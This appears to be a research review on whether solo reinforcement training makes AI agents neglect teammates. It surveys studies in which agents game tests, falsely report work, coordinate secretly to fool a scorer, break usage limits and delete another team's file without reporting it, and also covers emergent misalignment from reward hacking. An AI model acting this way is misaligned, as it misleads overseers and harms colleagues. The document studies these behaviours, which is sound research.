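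The sample is also strongly biased, because the agents that found the message board were mostly those that had got stuck. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks might have spent less time helping others. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Their examples may therefore make the agents sound kinder than they were.

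### Where the helping came from

A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

In a fraction of OpenAI's training, agents can hand work to other agents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI's review found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised their own ways to communicate during training. An agent might leave a note as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and realise that other agents were present. OpenAI believes the habit spread from the official collaboration training to tasks where agents were supposed to work alone.

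OpenAI adds that training then reinforced the habit. During one of the training runs used to produce the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI gives the example of a message in which an agent shares the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another.

That message could come from a generous agent or from one that wants something in return. An individual score rewards an agent for using an answer it finds, but posting an answer for others raises its own score only if another agent helps in return. Reinforcement learning on supposedly solo tasks could therefore have taught these agents to look for help. It is a weaker explanation for agents giving help without reward, which seems more likely to come from the official collaboration training.

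OpenAI formed its belief by reading records after the event, and did not test it by training a second copy of the model without the collaboration tool. Anderson thinks the cause matters for safety, because a tendency that comes from training agents to work under others would be less worrying than one that models pick up as a general way to score well. OpenAI's models are not the only ones to do this. Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute caught Mythos 5 agents coordinating across test runs that were meant to be separate.

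Both explanations weaken the hypothesis. If collaboration training led the agents to help each other, then a modest amount of it can outweigh a great deal of solo work, at least in this model. If individual scores led them to help, then RLVR doesn't reliably teach agents to ignore each other, because they learn to use other agents as soon as they encounter them. Agents that kept to their own assignments and worked alone, as the hypothesis predicts, would have caused far less trouble here. A few came closer to this when they read the board, judged the break-in unethical and went back to working alone.

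## Reward hacking and how far trained habits spread

Solo training can harm teamwork only if habits a model learns alone carry over to very different settings, such as from fixing a bug in a sealed sandbox to working with a colleague. Most of the evidence on this carry-over comes from studies of reward hacking, which researchers can produce in training and easily count afterwards. The same studies help identify what carries over, which could be concern for the model itself, the task or the score. These concerns lead to different behaviour when the score stops reflecting the quality of the work, or when somebody else could do the work just as well.

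### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, in 8.0%.

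The UK's AI Security Institute ran 475 cybersecurity tests on each of several slightly older models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three GPT-5 models. When the testers asked afterwards, most of the models would not admit to doing anything wrong.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eighty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test, a difference that is hard to explain only by how much solo training each model had.

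Cheating on a test also differs from neglecting a teammate. An agent that writes the expected answer into its program misleads whoever relies on the score, but takes nothing from a colleague. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. That is a clear case of overriding, but the overall rate counts it together with cheating that affects no colleague. Agents can also cheat and cooperate at once. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident risked failing their own tasks to help others fool the scorer.

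### From faulty tests to wider misconduct

The best-known evidence that trained habits spread widely comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with loopholes. After learning to cheat, the models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

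Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to get past them. Training lasted only 24 updates, and they repeated it five times. Models that learned to cheat ended up doing so in nearly every attempt.

The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model is an assistant at a trading firm. It learns from emails that the board will expand its trading program if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. This is the closest these studies come to self-centred treatment of a coworker, because the model would gain influence at a colleague's expense. The cheating models behaved worse on most of the ten measures in the overall misalignment score.

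The models that never learned to cheat are more informative about the hypothesis. They also worked alone for an automatic score, but their misalignment didn't increase in the same way. So the wider misconduct came from learning to cheat, and solo episodes were not enough to produce it. Training lasted only 24 updates, which is very short by commercial standards and limits the comparison.

Trained habits can also spread this way without reinforcement learning. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks, and the models became misaligned in other ways. Beneficial traits can spread too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that directly rewarding such traits improved behaviour across domains and under adversarial prompts.

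### The same cheat with permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues stopped most of the spread by describing the cheat as acceptable in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny repeated this, telling models in their prompts that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated.

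The actions and rewards were much the same with and without permission to cheat, so the difference must come from what the actions meant in context. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, but one that cheats against its developers' wishes practises breaking rules, which can carry over to other rules.

This reasoning suggests that habits from solo training should spread to teamwork less than forbidden cheating spreads to other misconduct. An agent that fixes a bug alone in a sandbox breaks no rule and lets nobody down, so its behavior resembles the permitted cheat. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same solo tasks and tell only one of them that colleagues are unavailable for this exercise. If being told this matters, that copy should work better with a partner afterwards.

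However, permission doesn't always help. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar experiment and found no measurable benefit.

The permission also seems to work only if it appears in the training episode itself. Jose and Stastny tried to teach it beforehand by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express that view, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

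The researchers suggest that the documents failed because pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. When they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, training the model to cheat did make its ethical reasoning focus more on consequences. Which traits spread from a trained behaviour therefore seems to depend on what the model already associates with it. Ordinary writing probably links cheating with dishonesty much more strongly than it links working alone with mistreating colleagues.

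### More work or only a higher score

An agent can also break a rule to do more real work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on tasks that separate doing more work from merely scoring higher. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The software does not enforce this limit, and the reward measures only completed work. The table compares the original model with one trained on that reward and one trained with a penalty for breaking the rules.

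| Measure | Before training | Reward for work only | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit and beat every permitted strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished the task without any violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit's terms (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when the limit was higher | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained only on work did get more done, so its violations could have come from concern for the task or concern for the score. A second task, which separates these explanations, required the agent to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, with the reward depending on the published report. After training, reported scores came close to the maximum but the agent did less actual repair, whereas an agent that cared about the task would have kept repairing the software.

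An agent's concern for its task can still harm its colleagues. If the outside service had been a shared budget, the first agent would have used up other people's share while doing excellent work. It would have overridden those people without preferring itself to them.

Shen's penalty shows how a solo score can take other people's limits into account. Let *V*ₛ be the best reward available by breaking a rule and *V*꜀ the best available without breaking one. Subtracting a penalty *λ* from every attempt with a violation makes the permitted strategy better when

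*λ* > *V*ₛ − *V*꜀

If the best permitted work earns a reward of 0.7 and the best forbidden work earns 1, any penalty above 0.3 makes the forbidden work score lower. Shen used a penalty of 1.

The restraint carried over to 32 new tasks with different rules, where the requirements for evidence and approval changed while the agent was working. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on work. Both completed all the real work. So an agent can learn to respect limits in solo episodes and apply this to other tasks, if its training score depends on respecting them.

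A model can learn a bad habit even when most of its training tasks don't reward it. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the limit, the model was breaking it and gaining reward from it in 97.9% of attempts after 128 updates. Commercial training sets are so large that some tasks of this kind probably go unnoticed.

### Where the effects stay narrow

Other experiments found much less spread. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks with loopholes. On new problems from a similar programming test, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on repairs to larger software projects and on simple writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful".

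Cheating on a thank-you note is much more like cheating on code than ignoring a colleague is. If cheating on thank-you notes barely increases, there is little reason to expect the model to start ignoring colleagues. These results may differ from Jose and Stastny's because of the model, the tasks, or how thoroughly each model learned to cheat.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a set of written principles, including never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to cheat on coding tasks but continued to cheat less than the original model on the writing tasks. A similar pattern for teamwork would be easy to miss. A model could stay considerate in conversation, where preference training shaped it, but lose the habit in long programming tasks, where most of the solo training took place.

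Reinforcement learning also tends to preserve a model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. They rewarded only success and didn't penalise departures from the original model. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on a set of unrelated tests barely moved. SFT reached similar levels of the new skill but made the model worse at old ones.

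Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works with the model's own attempts and makes some of them more common, while SFT can pull the model toward answers it would never have given. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *π*₀(*y*) ln(*π*₀(*y*)/*π*(*y*))

where *π*₀(*y*) is the probability of output *y* before training and *π*(*y*) is its probability afterwards. In the language models, this quantity on the new task explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but its correlation between the two quantities was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation.

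However, a small KL divergence doesn't protect rare habits. Suppose a model checks with other people in 1% of its attempts and training reduces this to 0.1%. That change could add as little as about 0.014 to the divergence, whereas halving a habit from 20% to 10% would add at least 0.044. A model can therefore stay very close to its original behaviour on average and still almost stop doing something that matters in a team. Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions, so they would not have detected this.

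The details of a reward can also decide whether a bad habit forms at all. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a model says whether a program is correct. It earns *b* for answering "correct", which nobody checks, and *r* for answering "buggy" with an example that makes the program fail. If its examples work with probability *p*, an honest attempt on a buggy program pays more on average than a bluff when

*pr* > *b*

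For one of the models, *p* was 0.735 before training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. No run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time. But when *pr* was three times *b*, the reward for finding faults also led two programming models to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

Rewarding unchecked claims could harm teamwork without making a model self-centred. An agent that had learned to say "done" whenever nobody checked might mislead a partner about what it had finished, even if it cared about that partner. One agent in CooperBench did mislead its partner about finished work.

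### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test of whether models care about the score. Graders and users normally want the same thing, so researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and guides in which the grader favours double quotation marks in code and users favour single ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in whichever style they believe the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

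The researchers used documents to teach these beliefs in advance because models can recognize a direct statement in the prompt as contrived. When the researchers stated the beliefs in the prompt instead, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and chose the users' style.

Let *R*₁ be how often a model uses a style when it believes that the grader favours it, and *R*₂ how often it does so when it believes that the grader opposes it. The measure is

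ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

A positive value means that the grader has more influence than the other party. The researchers took this measurement at four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to authority.

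Another experiment tested promise-keeping instead of coding style. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
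| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the measure above, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. An agent that cared only about the task, or that saw the supervisor as an obstacle, would break the promise under either belief. The late checkpoint usually kept the promise when it believed that honesty scored better, even though the documents in that condition described OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task.

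This is good evidence that reinforcement learning increased concern for the score in o3, but it comes from one training run, and the increase was weaker in some of the programming tests. The method may also be biased toward the grader in some models. When the researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users, it still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. But a constant bias can't explain a change between checkpoints.

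Learning to cheat made the models' coding style depend more on their beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research had trained two open models with RLVR on programming tasks, and both learned to edit the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, changing the belief about the grader shifted the use of one coding style by 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

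Pursuit of a high score might also explain why o3 often withheld information in the company experiment. It may have treated its own revenue as its score, which would fit its large improvement when sharing earned a bonus. This is only a conjecture, because the released o3 had further training and nobody has measured what it treated as the score in that experiment.

Researchers could test this by using invented documents to change whether a model believes graders score the joint result or each agent separately. If the model withheld help under both beliefs, even when helping would not set back its own work, self-centred framing would explain its behaviour better than concern for the score.

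### Cheating that passes between teammates

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed in 17 experiments that agents learn from one another which answers get accepted. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program always failed. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In some conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

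The figures below are from several of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record of honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These agents read their teammates' work closely and changed their own behaviour because of it, which a model that treated teammates as background would not do. They may have been looking for a method as much as for approval, since the cheat was often the only working example of how to pass, and many agents copied it even when it had not helped the teammate.

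However, the approval alone also increased cheating. In another experiment, single agents with no teammate's work to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the prompt included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, agents with an empty team record cheated in 4 of 68.

Teammates could also discourage cheating. When an honest agent warned the group about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had succeeded, and 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents listened to a colleague unless the advice conflicted with evidence of what would pass. This behavior fits concern for the score better than indifference to other agents.

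Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents where no agent's work carried a label, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

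Vaid didn't train any models, so the experiments can't show whether RLVR caused this sensitivity. Heavy training in reasoning doesn't seem necessary for it, since GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, went from cheating 9% of the time to 86% after seeing a single accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

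Cheating spread in a similar way among agents at Google DeepMind, though nobody had planted a cheat. One hundred agents were working together on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic checker. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within half an hour the group had "solved" the other 34, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter that quotes DeepMind's account. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents looking for good techniques in the library found fraudulent proofs instead.

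DeepMind says that some agents were reluctant to cheat at first but gave in to competitive pressure. That sounds more like concern for oneself than anything in Vaid's experiments does, though an agent trying only to get a high score would have been under the same pressure. Concern for the task doesn't explain the cheating, because a false proof leaves the problem unsolved. Other agents reported the cheating to the group but had no tools to stop it.

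## What changes when models are trained with partners

If solo training teaches a model to treat tasks as its own, training it with partners on a shared score should weaken the habit. But a weaker habit wouldn't prove that solo training caused it, because partner training also gives a model practice at working with others.

A convincing experiment would need to compare a model trained with partners to a copy trained alone with the same amount of compute, because otherwise any improvement could come from extra training. It would also need to test both copies with partners and tasks that neither had seen in training, since agents that train together may learn only each other's habits.

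### MAGRPO: one score for two programmers

In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended GRPO to several models that act together (MAGRPO). In their programming experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, wrote a Python program together. A helper agent wrote a function called `aux`, and a main agent wrote the required function. They worked at the same time and couldn't exchange messages, so the main agent knew it could call `aux` but not what `aux` would do.

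For each problem, both agents write *G* answers. The software joins the helper's first answer to the main agent's first, the second to the second, and so on, which produces *G* complete programs. It scores each program and gives both agents the same score. The advantage of program *g* is

*A*₍g₎ = *R*₍g₎ − (*R*₍1₎ + … + *R*₍G₎)/*G*

where *R*₍g₎ is the team's score for that program. Each agent then updates its own parameters as in solo GRPO, but with this shared advantage.

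If four programs score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The helper gets −0.4 for the last program even if its function was perfect and the main agent misused it. This unfairness largely averages out over many problems, as it does for the steps of a solo attempt. The shared score rewards the helper for writing functions that its partner is likely to use correctly, which a solo score can't do.

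The score includes a bonus if the main function calls `aux`, and a further bonus if the main function also does substantial work of its own. A model working alone can't earn either bonus, so the fairest comparison is the percentage of tests passed. HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems, and CoopHumanEval is a set the researchers put together from problems that divide naturally into parts.

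| Set-up | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after solo GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3-billion-parameter models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| The same pair after MAGRPO | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| A pair after MAGRPO, with feedback and a second turn | 68.4 | 75.0 |

With the same prompts, MAGRPO raised the pair's score by 19 points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval. Solo GRPO raised the larger model's score by only 1 to 3 points, so extra coding practice probably explains little of the pair's gain. Unwillingness can't explain the pair's poor start, because the agents had no way to talk and no separate goals. They had to learn the skill of anticipating each other.

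The trained pair's lead over the solo-trained model is less impressive. Without feedback, the pair did worse on HumanEval and 4.5 points better on CoopHumanEval. Several of the paper's other CoopHumanEval scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test set had only about 16 problems. The pair given a second turn did best, but it received comments on its errors that the solo-trained model didn't get.

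A team reward didn't always stop an agent from doing its partner's work. The main agent often wrote a complete solution of its own, to run if the helper's function, `aux`, failed. In one problem, which asked for the larger of two values that could be numbers or text, `aux` crashed on some text and the main agent's backup took over. Because the helper sometimes made mistakes, the backup raised the joint score, even though an observer might call it working alone. Duplicating a partner's work is therefore weak evidence of self-centred framing unless the observer knows how reliable the partner is.

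The agents also found more efficient ways to divide the work. For a problem about swapping upper-case and lower-case letters, the main agent went through the text and had `aux` convert each character. This kind of division produced more errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that the main agent usually settled for the more cautious approaches when it had few training problems suited to teamwork.

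### AT-GRPO and a better control

Longer exchanges make it harder to compare attempts. By the second turn, one agent may have a good draft to work from and another a bad one, so their next answers don't show which agent made the better choice. *Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with AT-GRPO, which compares answers separately for each agent and turn. Each agent writes four answers to the same prompt, and the episode continues from the best one.

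AT-GRPO rewards each agent for its own part as well as for the team's result. In a team with a programmer and a tester, both agents earn a reward when the program passes a trusted set of tests. The tester also earns a reward when its own tests pass on a program known to be correct. Without this second reward, a careless tester could do well just by having a good programmer as a partner.

On long planning tasks, the trained teams reached 96% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14% to 47% for single agents trained with GRPO. The average gains were about 4% to 8% on coding and 9% to 18% on maths. But on these tasks the single agent had one turn, while the team had up to four and could act on test results or calculations between turns. A single agent could also benefit from checking its work and trying again, so some of the gain may not come from having a partner.

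Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, used a much better control. They trained one copy of a model alone, then put it in every role of a team and compared that team with one whose members had trained together. They tested three kinds of team and three sizes of Qwen3 model on maths and code. The table gives percentage accuracy on maths for the middle size (1.7 billion parameters), with a separately trained model for each role.

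| Team | Before training | After training together |
|---|---|---|
| A generator, and an evaluator that can ask for another try | 28.7 | 57.6 |
| Three voters, and an aggregator that picks or combines answers | 31.2 | 50.9 |
| A planner, three workers, and a synthesizer that writes the answer | 32.1 | 55.5 |

Training together helped every team a great deal, but a solo-trained model filling all the roles matched or beat the voting and planning teams on both maths and code. Solo training therefore prepared the model for those roles about as well as team training did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that solo training makes models unfit for teamwork.

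The exception was the generator and evaluator. With a separate model for each role, they beat the solo-trained control on maths at every size and on code at the two smaller sizes. The evaluator learned to send back answers that had run out of space, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. This is a joint strategy, though not a very social one. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting a solo-trained model write one longer answer closed most of its gap with the trained pair.

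After team training, the voters, the workers and the generator on its first try were all less accurate at maths than the solo-trained model. A team score can reward a voter for a wrong answer when the other two are right, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because voters trained on their own scores were also less accurate.

These results are limited evidence about cooperation. Zeng and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and the solo and team versions used different amounts of computation. The software also decided who sent what to whom, so a voter could not withhold its answer or replace another agent's. The control shows that solo-trained models can fill fixed roles, but not whether they would help if they had a choice.

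### Training a model to delegate

The orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* does have such a choice, because it can either do a task itself or create subagents. The Kimi Team gave it the reward

*r* = *λ*₁*r*₍parallel₎ + *λ*₂*r*₍finish₎ + *r*₍task₎

where *r*₍task₎ measures the final result, *r*₍parallel₎ rewards creating subagents, and *r*₍finish₎ rewards subagents that complete their work. The first bonus counters serial collapse, the tendency to do everything alone. But it also creates a new way to cheat, because an orchestrator can collect it by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do. The second bonus counters that. The team gradually reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, so that by the end only the task result counted.

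The training also discouraged working alone, because the limit on an episode's length counted only the steps of the longest-running subagent in each parallel group. If three subagents work in parallel for 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps, including one for the orchestrator. An orchestrator that did all the work itself would use 52. Many training tasks were too long for one agent to finish within the limit, though the prompts contained no instruction to delegate. In the two-option model of consultation, this amounts to making *C* larger than *N*.

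At release, *Kimi K2.5* could direct up to 100 subagents. Using them raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 60.6% to 78.4%. Most of that gain may come from keeping each agent's working text short, because a single agent that regularly discarded old material scored 74.9%. It is unclear how much the bonuses contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot's public account gives too little detail for others to reproduce the training.

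We can learn little about self-centred framing from the orchestrator's success. An orchestrator whose goal is to finish its own task would also learn to delegate under these conditions, because subagents help it finish. The subagents have no tasks of their own, so the orchestrator never has to weigh their work against its own. This kind of training can stop a model from working alone without changing whether it treats other agents as tools.

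### Partners without a shared score

Training with partners can even make a model greedier if each agent has its own score. Liu, Chen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose option 1 or option 2. The team earns 10 if both choose option 1, 7 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose option 2. The table shows one way to divide those totals, with the first agent's share listed first.

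| | Second agent chooses 1 | Second agent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| First agent chooses 2 | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents choose option 1, either can gain a point by switching to option 2, although the team loses three. Once one has switched, neither can gain by changing again, so the pair can get stuck at a team total of 7. If each agent instead receives the team's total, option 1 is always better, since choosing it over option 2 raises the total from 7 to 10 when the other agent chooses option 1 and from 0 to 7 when the other chooses option 2.

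In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in real training. They had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play three social dilemmas against themselves and rewarded each player for its own points. All of the models became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, which used the neutral labels A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it, every model was more cooperative before training than after.

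In their most elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

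The pair earns most if both tell the truth about their hands and the player who values the coins more takes all ten. That makes 100 points a round, or 50 each on average, because the winning hand changes sides. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The greedy agents ended up with exactly that average, having learned to report their hands honestly and then ask for every coin.

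The researchers also trained a second kind of agent on the sum of both players' points, and a third kind with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows average points per round when these agents, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, played one another.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed points | Summed points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
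| Summed points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The first two rows come closer to separating the effects of practice and reward than anything in MAGRPO or AT-GRPO. Both kinds of agent started from the same model and practised the same game with a partner, but one learned to take everything and the other learned to share almost perfectly. So practice with a partner isn't enough to teach sharing, and the reward has a large effect of its own.

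This complicates both the hypothesis and the remedy. These agents became greedy because they trained with partners they could take points from, and a solo coding task has no partners. A developer who added partners to address worries about solo training, but kept individual scores, could create the problem they were trying to fix.

Summed rewards have a weakness too, since the cooperative agents lost badly to greedy ones. Advantage Alignment teaches agents to return good treatment and bad. Let *A*ₜ be how much better than average things go for the agent after its action in round *t*, and *B*ₜ the same for its partner. The method reinforces the action according to

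*A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ Σ₍k<t₎ *γ*^(t−k) *A*ₖ

where *β* sets the strength of the second term and *γ*, a number of at most 1, can give recent rounds more weight. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that set the partner back.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible against fixed opponents. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. The agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more.

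The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with an Olmo model failed. Advantage Alignment agents also took somewhat more than their share from partners that always cooperated. That may be acceptable between strangers, but colleagues on one project would do better with a joint score.

A joint score can also give models too little information to learn from. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewards based only on wins and losses did not reliably teach models to play games with hidden roles. The models improved when teammates trained together and received additional rewards for reading and influencing other players.

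### Training for human partners

For most users, the partner that matters is a person, and a model most often consults that person by asking what they want. Rewarding a model for its next reply discourages such questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately wrote an incorrect program, assuming that the user wanted everything in lower case and common words removed. A model trained with the paper's method asked about the details first and then wrote a correct one. A grader that checks only the first reply for a working program would give both models zero.

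One method scores a reply by the conversation it leads to. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average quality of the resulting conversations. Quality includes success at the task, a penalty for long text, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. In document editing, this worked better than rewarding the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward covered the same three things, so looking ahead itself helped.

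The habit of asking for clarification carried over to a new kind of task. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on coding conversations, then gave it clear and ambiguous questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72% compared with 90%, so it had partly learned to ask more often whether or not a question was ambiguous. In a writing study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the baselines, and people spent 10.4% less time.

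Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tested what happens when an agent is rewarded only for the task. They gave an agent based on the open model Seed-OSS-36B vague descriptions of software bugs and had it find the functions that needed changing. The agent could ask a simulated user questions. The full reward added a small bonus for asking only questions that the user could answer easily, and penalties for harder ones. It also added a similar bonus for following the user's preferences, such as a particular answer format, and penalties for violating them.

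| Reward | Found the right functions | Little effort for the user | Followed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task, effort and preferences | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding only the task improved the agent's work as much as the full reward did, but the agent followed preferences less often than before training. In a second experiment, on web research, its score for following preferences fell from 64.8 to 48.2 out of 100. This was the clearest damage, since the score for user effort hardly changed in either experiment.

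Without the reward for sparing the user effort, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or would have to investigate. In solo episodes, one would expect it to ask less. The difference is that somebody was there to answer, so a question could help with the task, and the agent lost no reward by taking up the user's time. A reward that leaves out the user's effort is enough to explain this result, although it resembles self-centred framing, with the user as a tool.

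With the full reward, the agent learned when to ask questions. It asked at least one in nearly every session with a vague request, up from about half, and seldom asked when the request was precise. It also improved on preferences that were absent from its training. After training, its success rate on complete repairs rose from 29% to about 36% when the descriptions were vague, but fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%, when they were precise.

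In one study, 33 programmers rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, the original model 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. They found the trained agent's questions helpful but sometimes excessive or generic, and it asked more high-effort questions than the other two models did. The simulated user evidently did not fully reflect what real people find tiresome.

### Solo controls and unfamiliar partners

None of these results comes from a comparison with a solo-trained model that used the same computation and faced unfamiliar partners and tasks.

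| Study | Closest control | Partners and tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | A larger model trained alone | The training partner, on similar problems |
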